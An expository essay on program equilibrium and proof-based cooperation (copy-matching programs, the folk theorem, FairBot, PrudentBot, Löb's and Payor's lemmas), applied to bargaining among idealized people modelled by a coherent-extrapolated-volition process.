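# Program Equilibrium Among Simulated Idealized People Who Can Read Each Other's Decision Policies

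## Simulated idealized people and the games they could play

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and then act on that instead of on a list of values written by its designers. Program equilibrium comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It concerns games in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code.

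Program equilibrium is relevant to simulated idealized people because people disagree, and probably still would to some extent however much they learned. A computation that models what billions of people would want therefore ends up with many idealized people who want different things. If it can show each of them how the others make decisions, they can check whether someone's policy really is "I'll cooperate if you will." It is an open question whether such policies would lead everyone to a fair compromise, or whether they would just bargain over which policies to adopt instead.

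### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him get it. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in the essay's sense of the word, is box B, because he would have asked for that box had he known. Extrapolating someone's volition means making the same kind of correction for much harder questions, using a detailed model of the person's mind.

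In the essay, Yudkowsky asks what people would want under four conditions. The first is that they know more, as with the diamond. The second is that they think faster, which he stretches to cover thinking better. The third is that they are more the people they wish they were. For example, Fred wants to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. Fred actually just hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred, so the murder doesn't count as something he wants. The fourth is that people have "grown up farther together". People don't form their views in isolation, so the model should include how they influence each other's opinions.

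The extrapolation process here means the whole computation, both modelling people and combining the results, and an idealized party is one of the modelled people. Yudkowsky's later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists only three conditions. The idealized parties know everything the AI knows; they think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments; and they know themselves perfectly, with better self-control or a better ability to change themselves. The restatement omits the earlier condition that they grew up together. This omission matters because that was the only condition that put idealized parties in contact with one another.

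Yudkowsky wants to approximate an ideal in which we could insert new knowledge into someone's mind, have them think for a year, and see what they believe after fifty more years of growing up. The actual computation could model people much more crudely. It might only establish, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. That could be enough to find out what humanity wants, but a population statistic has no decision policy to read, so the idea of programs reading each other presupposes more detailed modelling.

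The word "coherent" means that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that elsewhere the AI should keep acceptable options open and not try to decide for itself. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips if nearly everyone would want to avoid that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone if people would disagree about them.

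Agreement is a matter of degree, and a majority doesn't decide the outcome. In the 2004 essay, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. Stopping something takes less agreement than bringing about one specific future. If the wishes don't cohere, Yudkowsky accepts that "humanity doesn't want anything" and would have the process fail safely instead of forcing a result. He had reason to hope for more agreement, because some quarrels rest on mistakes about facts and others on impulses that people would rather not have.

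Later in the same essay, however, he treats the rules as only guesses about a pleasant future. This is partly because he worries that if people have to compromise on everything, they also have to compromise on whether to stop compromising, and then they may never be able to stop.

### Where bargaining comes in

Pizza toppings are an easy case because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else's. But a reader points out in a comment beneath the Arbital page that many people also have preferences about what happens in the world beyond their own lives, and that fulfilling any of these takes resources that could have gone to another wish. Suppose one idealized party wants a continent left wild and another wants cities on it. Keeping the options open means building no cities for now, which is what the first party wanted.

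In an example from Arbital, two people ask you for juice and you can bring only one kind. You look for a juice they would both like. If there isn't one, you find a juice that one likes and the other is lukewarm about, and flip a coin or do something similar to decide who wins. At that point you are settling a conflict rather than looking for what they agree on, and the loser can fairly ask why you used a coin and why the odds were even.

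The page proposes that in larger conflicts, each party has limited influence and uses it on what it cares about most. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model. A few committed vegans could then protect animals against a majority that hardly minds either way, though they would have to "expend some negotiating strength". But people can also try to increase their share of influence. Wei Dai (2010), in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, imagines a Dr. Evil who learns that the process will start in a week and will weigh all humans equally. He uploads himself and makes a trillion slightly different copies, leaving the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight.

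Dr. Evil changes the head count from outside, but an idealized party could influence the outcome more subtly from within. Suppose a process searches for a plan that all its parties would accept, and one of them would reject any plan that gave her less than seven tenths of whatever is in dispute. The process finds no acceptable plan that gives her less, so she gets seven tenths. She gets that share because of her policy for refusing plans, without lying about what she wants.

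So a party who knows that the process is computing a compromise has a reason to be a party who often refuses. If anything, the idealizing conditions make this worse, because she knows what the AI knows, including how the compromise works, and is better able to change herself. Yudkowsky saw a mild version of the problem in 2004, when he wrote that he would like his own choices to count, but not in a way that would tempt him to manipulate his extrapolated vote. In the later restatement, the process deletes certain strategic thoughts from its models.

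A modelled person might care about what happens outside the model, as the simulated players do in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024). Those players care only about their effect on the real world. They are abstract agents, not idealized people, but they are the nearest published analogue to a modelled party acting to shape the result.

### Prediction, negotiation and inspection

The game the idealized parties play depends on how the process uses its models of them. The simplest process would predict each person's answers separately and combine them by a fixed rule, so the parties would never interact. Someone who knows the rule might still answer strategically, as voters sometimes do, but her answer couldn't depend on how anyone else decides.

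Or the process could let the modelled people negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a small version of this, a prompt that has a language model list everyone involved in a situation and the possible actions, then simulate a negotiation among these people as rational actors seeking mutual benefit. Everyone takes part, even if the story puts some of them elsewhere. The parties can make offers, threats and promises. But they still can't see how anyone else decides, so if one says "I'll go along if you do," the others have to guess whether it is true.

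The remaining possibility is mutual inspection, in which the process lets each party read the others' decision policies. Only this possibility gives a program game. A policy can now include conditions about other policies, and a party can check a promise by reading the policy that will carry it out.

Yudkowsky describes the ideal as a model of individual minds and their social interaction, which covers prediction and some negotiation. Neither his 2004 essay nor the later restatement proposes that the parties read one another's policies. The literature on programs that read each other's code is older and developed separately, though Yudkowsky contributed to both. In the 1980s Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, that reads the other player's code and cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The computer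 scientist Moshe Tennenholtz later arrived at the same program and introduced the term "program equilibrium", also in 2004. Yudkowsky co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), on programs that cooperate after proving things about each other, but that work grew out of puzzles in decision theory.

There seems to be no published model of simulated idealized people playing a program game, so treating them as players in one is partly an inference. The mathematics is the same whether a policy belongs to a trading algorithm or a simulated person, but the theorems hold only if their assumptions do, and nobody has shown that idealized people would satisfy those assumptions.

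### Program games

The base game is the underlying conflict, defined by the actions available to each party and what each combination of actions is worth to each of them. With two parties, u₁(a₁, a₂) is what party 1 gets when it takes action a₁ and party 2 takes a₂.

A program is a complete decision policy that takes the other party's program as input and returns an action. In the program game the parties choose programs instead of actions. If they choose p₁ and p₂, party 1 ends up playing p₁(p₂), party 2 ends up playing p₂(p₁), and party 1 receives

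u₁( p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁) ).

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) state two assumptions that are common in this setting: the parties submit their programs simultaneously, and every program eventually returns an answer against every other. The second assumption is restrictive because two programs that each wait for the other's answer would never return one.

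*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, along with software. A program can also base its choices on what it can prove about another program. In an example from DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in to that demand. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. An idealized party's program would be her entire way of deciding, given how the others decide.

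A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no party gains by switching its own program alone. If two parties use programs p₁ and p₂, each program does at least as well against the other as any replacement would. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes this as a Nash equilibrium of the program game, in which each party's choice is its program. The definition leaves open whether everyone could do better by changing programs together, and whether the result is fair.

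Some more terms are about outcomes. An outcome is efficient if you can't improve it for one party without making another worse off. A party's security level is the payoff that the others can hold it down to by doing their worst. If party 2 picks the action that is most damaging to party 1, and party 1 then responds as well as possible, party 1 gets

v₁ = min over a₂ of ( max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, a₂) ),

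where either side may also randomize. Security levels set the floor for what a program equilibrium can give, by a result that game theorists call the folk theorem.

The disagreement outcome is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a bargaining game as one in which either everyone accepts a proposed compromise or bargaining fails completely. In DiGiovanni's model, for example, if Alice locks in a demand for 50% of some resource and Bob locks in a demand for 70%, each falls back on an outside option, which might be leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. Arbital calls the disagreement outcome the "negotiation baseline". It is easy to confuse with the security level, which assumes that the others are actively trying to harm you, whereas disagreement might only mean that the AI does nothing and people keep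 what they have.

### Two small games

The Prisoner's Dilemma has two parties, each of whom cooperates or defects. Party 1's payoff comes first.

| | Party 2 cooperates | Party 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Party 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues require only that defecting against a cooperator scores highest, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. With the numbers used here, defecting brings one more point whatever the other party does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). So both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

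The parties have little to argue about. The lopsided outcomes, 3 for one and 0 for the other, are also efficient, but a party can always secure 1 by defecting and would never agree to 0. Lotteries aside, that leaves mutual cooperation as the only agreement that beats mutual defection for both. Enforcing it is the problem, because each party gains by breaking it. Idealizing the parties doesn't obviously help. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes someone who tends to cooperate in this game until they learn some game theory, and then defects.

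In the division game, two parties each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total at most 10, each party receives the number it named. If they total more, both get nothing. The parties could again be dividing the continent, this time cut into ten parts. The disagreement outcome is 0 for both, and so is the security level, since either party can hold the other to 0 by naming 10.

Every split that totals exactly 10 is efficient, from 0 and 10 through 5 and 5 to 10 and 0, which makes eleven of them. Every one is also a Nash equilibrium of the base game. If you expect the other party to name 4, you should name 6. Asking for 5 wastes a point and asking for 7 loses everything. So an agreement, once both expect it, needs no enforcing at all. What the parties lack is a way to pick one of the eleven, and they want different ones. (There is a twelfth equilibrium, in which both name 10 and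 get nothing. Neither can gain by backing down alone.)

DiGiovanni and colleagues call conflicts of this kind, where the parties prefer different efficient equilibria, "bargaining problems". Their example is two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for people who each want a different time slot. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands because they begin with different assumptions or reason differently when computation is limited.

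Conditional policies work very differently in the two games. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, expects binding commitments to make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but warns that they could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two parties who each adopt the policy "I'll cooperate if you will" are aiming for the same outcome. In the division game, "I'll take six and leave you four, if you agree" is just as good a conditional policy, but both parties can demand six, and if neither program has a less demanding fallback, both get nothing.

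## The case that mutual inspection makes cooperation stable

Optimists about mutual inspection think that parties who can read each other's policies can cooperate without anyone forcing them to. The argument predates program equilibrium and was originally about people. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that even selfish people do better as cooperators if others can see what kind of people they are.

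### Visible dispositions

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for her at the time, so she defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone she recognizes as another constrained maximizer and defects against everyone else. Gauthier calls people "translucent" because they can't read each other's minds but often predict each other correctly. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, summarizes why this favours the constrained maximizer: you are more likely to pass for one if you are one, and rational people cooperate only with those they expect to restrain themselves in return.

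Gauthier also worked out how good people have to be at recognizing each other. With the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects), suppose a fraction r of the people you might meet are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognize each other with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one with probability q. An average meeting is then worth

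1 + r·p − (1 − r)·q to a constrained maximizer, and

1 + 2·r·q to a straightforward one.

Constrained maximizers do better than cheats if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other when they meet, q is the chance that a cheat fools a constrained maximizer when they meet, and r is the fraction of the population who are constrained maximizers. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. If only a tenth is constrained, p must be more than eleven times q.

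Mutual inspection would make recognition perfect, so p would be 1 and q would be 0. The constrained maximizer then gets 1 + r, which is more than the straightforward maximizer's 1 as long as anyone else is constrained.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), the philosopher Derek Parfit grants for the sake of argument that we can't deceive each other and that it may therefore be better to have a cooperative disposition, but he denies that it must then be rational to act on it. Someone who became a cooperator to win your trust may still find, once you have trusted her, that she would do better by cheating. In a program game she can't reconsider, because she chooses a program once and it determines her action.

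### "I will if you will"

A more basic problem is that the constrained maximizer's policy may not settle what she does. Suppose Alice will cooperate if Bob does, and Bob will cooperate if Alice does. Their policies are consistent with both cooperating and with both defecting. If Alice imitates Bob and Bob does the opposite of Alice, no pair of actions is consistent with their policies. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2007), in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, give the example of two shops that each advertise televisions for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices lets both shops keep their promise.

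The game theorist Nigel Howard got around this by arranging policies in levels. At the bottom level, each party simply cooperates or defects. One level up, a party can choose a rule for responding to the other's action, and above that, the other party can choose a rule for responding to those rules. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at the third level, for example if one party imitates and the other cooperates only with an imitator. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* asks how the parties decide which level they are playing at and which of them imitates.

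In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) wrote the agents as computer programs and ran them against each other in tournaments. A literal version of Gauthier's policy might never produce a move against its own copy, since each copy would wait for the other's move. Danielson built an approximation that cooperates with itself and with programs that always cooperate, and defects against programs that always defect. His reciprocal cooperator does the same, except that it defects against unconditional cooperators, which gets it 3 instead of 2 with the payoffs above. Neither program can produce a move against every possible opponent.

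A simpler way to avoid the circle is to respond to the other party's policy instead of its action. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive with everyone else. Two flexible lawyers don't have to predict each other's behaviour, because they only need to know each other's type. If the divorce has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a spouse never does worse with a flexible lawyer than with a tough one or no lawyer.

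### A program that cooperates with its copies

Programs can check each other's text directly, whereas lawyers rely on reputations, which can be wrong. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the same copy-matching program as McAfee and J. V. Howard. It cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they differ. Howard wrote a version in BASIC that printed "Same Program" or "Different Program".

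A program that compares texts avoids the circle because it never has to run its opponent. Tennenholtz traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who pointed out in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

To see whether two copy-matching programs are in equilibrium, suppose party 1 keeps the program and party 2 considers all the alternatives.

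| Party 2's program | Party 1's action | Party 2's action | Party 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Any other text that ends up cooperating | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
| Any other text that ends up defecting | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Any other text that cooperates with probability x | Defect | Random | 1 − x |

Party 1 defects whenever the two programs' texts differ, so any program with different text gives party 2 at most 1, and party 2 can't gain by switching. Nor can party 2 disguise a cheating program as the cooperative one, because a program with exactly the same text would also cooperate. The same reasoning applies to party 1.

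Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because if your opponent's program ignores yours, you can't do better than defect. So inspection makes cooperation stable once both parties choose it, but they could still end up in the equilibrium where both defect.

### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz then generalizes the result from the Prisoner's Dilemma to every game with finitely many actions. For two parties with security levels v₁ and v₂, the theorem is that x₁ and x₂ are the payoffs of some program equilibrium exactly when

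- the parties could get x₁ and x₂ on average in the base game, with each choosing an action or randomizing independently of the other, and
- x₁ is at least v₁ and x₂ is at least v₂.

Game theorists call this a folk theorem after a similar result about repeated games. People who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any arrangement by using later rounds to punish whoever breaks it. Here the parties play only once, so the threat of punishment has to be in the program itself.

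To prove that every such pair of payoffs is possible, you pick a target outcome that gives the parties x₁ and x₂, and write a single text for both to submit. The text lists what each party does in the target outcome. It also lists, for each party, the action or mix of actions that holds the other down to its security level. The program compares the texts and plays its own party's part in the target outcome if they match. If they don't match, it punishes. (The two programs can have the same text and still act differently, because each has access to a number identifying its party.)

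If both parties submit this text, they get x₁ and x₂. If party 2 submits anything else, party 1's program punishes it and party 2 gets at most v₂, which is no more than x₂. The same reasoning applies to party 1, so neither party has a reason to switch.

No program equilibrium gives a party less than its security level. With two parties, each can randomize in a way that guarantees this level on average, whatever the other does. A party getting less could do better by switching to a program that ignores its opponent and randomizes that way.

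The copy-matching program is the special case where the target is mutual cooperation and the punishment is defection, but the parties could choose a different target in the same game. Suppose party 2 always cooperates and party 1 cooperates only half the time. Party 1 then averages 2.5 and party 2 averages 1. Party 2 does no better than under mutual defection, but it can't gain by switching because its security level is also 1. The main objection to the optimistic view is that there are so many equilibria, though an optimist can reply that they include the fair ones.

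### Lotteries and slow programs

Tennenholtz's theorem excludes some useful agreements because his programs randomize independently. Kalai and colleagues show this with two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both enter, each gets 1, and if neither does, both get nothing. If the firms randomize independently, the highest equal payoff they can reach is about 2.78 each, when each enters with probability 5/9, because about half the time they both enter or both stay out. If they could flip one coin to decide who enters, they would average 5 each.

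The firms can generate this coin flip themselves. Each secretly picks 0 or 1 at random and includes it in what it submits. If the numbers match, firm 1 enters, and if they differ, firm 2 does. Neither firm can bias the result, because as long as one of them picks at random, the numbers match half the time whatever the other does. If the firms name different lotteries, each punishes the other. Kalai and colleagues use a finer version of this method to prove a folk theorem for two parties that includes every shared lottery that gives each party at least its security level on average. Two idealized parties could jointly generate the coin flip in Arbital's juice example.

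Tennenholtz's programs also contain no loops, which guarantees that they finish. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program, but each step of computation multiplies a party's payoff by a number slightly below 1, such as 1 − 10⁻¹², and a party whose program never finishes gets nothing. The parties can get as close as they like to the payoffs of any suitable shared lottery, provided that payoffs are never negative, each party has something to gain over its punishment payoff, and the multiplier is close enough to 1.

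Fortnow's programs instead punish a mismatch between the texts by running the opponent to find out what it will do and then picking the most damaging response. Being readable makes a party easier to trust, but since the programs can't randomize, it also removes the protection of being unpredictable. This can push a party below its security level, the payoff it could otherwise guarantee itself. Suppose two parties each show heads or tails, and party 2 gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. By randomizing, party 2 can normally guarantee itself an average of 1/2. But if party 1's program can work out what party 2 will show, it shows the other side, and party 2 gets 0.

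Fortnow's approach works even when the base game has no equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins $100, or they split the money if they tie. Whatever number you expect the other player to name, you want to name a higher one. Fortnow has both players submit programs that name 1 if the texts match, and otherwise run the other program and name its answer plus 1. Both players get slightly less than $50, and neither can gain by trying to outbid the other.

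### Agreements without an enforcer

With these results, idealized parties could make agreements that hold without courts or police. They also wouldn't need reputations or the prospect of future dealings, which matters because an extrapolation process might run only once.

Suppose each party can either report its wishes frankly or exaggerate how much it would hate to compromise. Exaggerating wins resources from a frank party, but if everyone exaggerates, the reports don't show what anyone cares about most, and everyone gets a worse compromise. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each party could adopt the policy of reporting frankly if everyone else has exactly the same policy and exaggerating otherwise. Nobody would then gain by being the only one to exaggerate.

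The extrapolation process would still have to show the parties one another's real policies and then act on those policies, not on later versions of them. But it wouldn't have to decide what was fair or judge whether anyone had broken a promise. Kalai and colleagues point out that whoever sets up their system needs to know only which actions are available, not how much the players value the results.

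The process would also affect which agreements are stable, because it would determine what the parties can do to each other. If it ruled out the cruellest punishments, the security levels could rise, and some very lopsided agreements would no longer be stable. Nobody carries out a punishment in equilibrium, but what a party will settle for still depends on how bad the punishment would be.

### One added space

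The main weakness of copy-matching is that the texts have to be identical. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) reports that Howard himself noticed that adding a few spaces to a program would make it count as a different type of player. In most programming languages, the spaces don't change what the program does. But if two parties submit copy-matching programs and one has an extra space, both defect and get 1 instead of 2. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle".

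Larger groups make this worse. Tennenholtz's construction works for any number of parties, with everyone else punishing the first one whose text differs. Among billions of idealized people, one accidental difference in the text of someone who intended to cooperate would make all the others punish that person.

Idealized people's programs are also very unlikely to match by chance. Two people who would both gladly cooperate could reach that decision through different memories and habits of thought, which are all part of their programs. To match, they would have to set these aside and agree beforehand to adopt a common text. Kalai and colleagues admit that their construction needs "substantial coordination" to achieve anything better than mutual punishment. They suggest a default plan, such as the one with the highest total payoff, but the parties would still have to accept it.

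No general procedure can determine whether any two programs always behave alike, so comparing what programs do instead of how they are written will not always work. Nakayama extended Howard's program to recognize programs similar to it as well as exact copies, which lets more pairs cooperate.

Van der Hoek and his co-authors have each program check only whether the other will cooperate with it, and cooperate if so. Two programs can then cooperate even if they are written differently, so spacing and style no longer matter. But each program's action again depends on the other's, a circularity that copy-matching avoided. Programs that search for proofs about each other can escape this circularity with the help of Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

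## Cooperation by proof and by simulation

Suppose Alice's policy is "I'll cooperate if I can prove that you'll cooperate with me," and Bob has written the same policy in his own way. Both cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues describe a policy they call FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If there is one, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that FairBot cooperates with itself, and he did so in an unpublished draft.

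FairBot's proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. You can encode programs and proofs as whole numbers, so "this program cooperates with that one" and "there is a proof of A" both become statements about numbers. Logicians write □A for the sentence "there is a proof of A", and ⊢ A to say that the axioms really do prove A.

Löb's theorem is then:

If ⊢ (□A → A), then ⊢ A.

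By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if there is a proof of A, then A is true," they also prove A. This is surprising because you might expect the axioms to prove that conditional for every sentence, even a false one. When A is "0 = 1", the conditional is equivalent to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which means that the axioms are consistent. Axioms that prove their own consistency therefore also prove that 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*.

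So Peano Arithmetic proves the conditional only for sentences that it can prove anyway. Programs that act on proofs can take advantage of this, because their code can make the conditional easy to prove. Let A be "Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's" and B be "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Alice's". The axioms prove each of these steps:

1. □A → B, because Bob's program cooperates if there is a proof that Alice's does.
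2. □B → A, for the same reason with the names swapped.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof that both cooperate gives you a proof about each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the first three steps.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Since there is a proof that both cooperate, each program finds a proof that the other will, and cooperates. The argument doesn't depend on how Alice and Bob wrote their programs. They can use different programming languages and even, as Barasz and colleagues show, axioms that contradict each other. A FairBot that assumes Peano Arithmetic is consistent still cooperates with one that assumes it is inconsistent.

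### Why the regress does no harm

Alice's program may seem to need a proof that Bob's program proves that Alice's program proves something, and so on forever, which no finite proof could contain. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty were asked what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

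They were wrong because the proof doesn't have to retrace the other program's search. It can use a sentence that refers to itself instead. Call this sentence L, and let it say, "If there is a proof of this sentence, both programs cooperate." The argument behind Löb's theorem then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. You can check that proof mechanically, so there is also a proof that L has a proof.
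2. L says that if it has a proof, both programs cooperate. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof that both cooperate.
3. The programs do cooperate if there is a proof that both will. So if there is a proof of L, both programs cooperate.
4. That is exactly what L says, so we have just proved L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Mutual defection would also be consistent with the two policies, but it isn't self-fulfilling in the same way. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of cooperation and defects otherwise, so a proof of defection doesn't make it do anything.

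### Unexploitable programs

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as its axioms prove only true statements, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate with it. It therefore never gets a payoff of 0 in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma.

Against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second condition makes PrudentBot defect against opponents that would cooperate with anyone.

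| Opponent | Result for FairBot | Result for PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Both cooperate: 2 each | Only the opponent cooperates: 3 for PrudentBot, 0 for the opponent |
| DefectBot | Both defect: 1 each | Both defect: 1 each |
| Copy-matching program | Both defect: 1 each | Both defect: 1 each |
| FairBot | Both cooperate: 2 each | Both cooperate: 2 each |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate: 2 each | Both cooperate: 2 each |

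PrudentBot's second test needs stronger axioms than its first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore adds that assumption for its second test. If it used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

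Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it checks only how the opponent plays against it. Once there is a proof that the program cooperates with FairBot, there is also a proof that FairBot cooperates back, so the program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. To do so, it also has to check how the opponent plays against a third program.

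Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of CooperateBot with a facetious example about a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it doesn't, so in a sense it cooperates with you. You still wouldn't repay it by infecting your friends. This defence is weaker when the opponent is an idealized party, because someone who cooperates unconditionally is still one of the people whose wishes the extrapolation process is meant to serve. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that if you cared about the virus's welfare, the payoffs would change and you might no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

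PrudentBot isn't the best possible program either, because no best program exists. For any program you choose, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except yours. Barasz and colleagues' example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They think you are unlikely to meet a TrollBot by accident, but an idealized person who wanted to punish prudence could adopt TrollBot as a policy.

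### Searches that stop

FairBot as described so far might search forever, so you couldn't run it. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which makes it possible to use a FairBot that stops searching at a fixed limit. This program is known in later work as DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks every proof of up to k characters, cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If k is large enough, two copies cooperate with each other.

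A limit of ten characters is too short even to prove that DefectBot defects, but Critch and colleagues are confident that a billion would be more than enough. Nobody has worked out how large the limit, k, has to be for two copies of DupocBot to cooperate. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests that mathematicians start by tabulating the smallest k for simple pairs of programs.

Searching through all possible proofs in alphabetical order would also take far too long, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But DupocBot doesn't have to search in that order. Critch and colleagues note that if the first candidate it checks is the proof of mutual cooperation, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. An extrapolation process could give the idealized parties this proof at the start, and they could check it themselves instead of taking it on trust.

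DupocBot cooperates with many programs besides copies of itself. Roughly, it cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. But if the opponent's code is too complex for a proof of up to k characters to show what it does, DupocBot defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated.

Programs can also cooperate without being certain that the opponent will. Critch and colleagues describe a version that searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When k is large and q is at least one half, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.98 for q = 0.99.

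### A shorter route

Critch's result still relies on the self-referential sentence L, which has little to do with the programs. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) avoids L with a lemma from James Payor. The new argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for the older one if you count the proof of Löb's theorem.

The programs have to be slightly different. Let x be "everyone cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove □x → x, which means that if there were a proof that everyone cooperates, everyone would. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* describes this as checking that the group is trustworthy. The lemma is:

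If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Its proof is short enough to give in full:

1. x → (□x → x). If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy in this sense.
2. □x → □(□x → x). So if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, there is a proof that the group is trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x. If there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, everyone cooperates, because that is how the programs work.
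4. □x → x. This follows from steps 2 and 3, and it says that the group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x). Step 4 is itself a proof that the group is trustworthy.
6. x. By steps 3 and 5, everyone cooperates.

The group can be any size. In a comment on the 2023 post, a reader also proves that a similar two-party program cannot be exploited.

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that this proof needs only two rules about provability. The first is that once you have proved a statement, you can conclude that it has a proof. The second is that if "A implies B" and A both have proofs, so does B. Löb's theorem needs a third assumption, that the axioms imply that if a statement has a proof, there is also a proof that it has one.

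Idealized people would presumably hold many beliefs with less than complete certainty, and according to *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025), Löb's theorem makes little sense for such beliefs. For example, you can be very confident that your weather forecast is accurate without thinking that it will rain. The post also calls cooperation based on Löb's theorem "very fragile", because a small difference in the parties' axioms can determine whether it works. This is a problem for PrudentBot, which needs the right axioms for each test, but not for two FairBots. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to probabilities, but the post doesn't give a general way of making decisions with it.

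### Benefit of the doubt

Critch and colleagues define a program that, unlike DupocBot, cooperates by default. It is called CUPOD, or CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. If its axioms are sound, it never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

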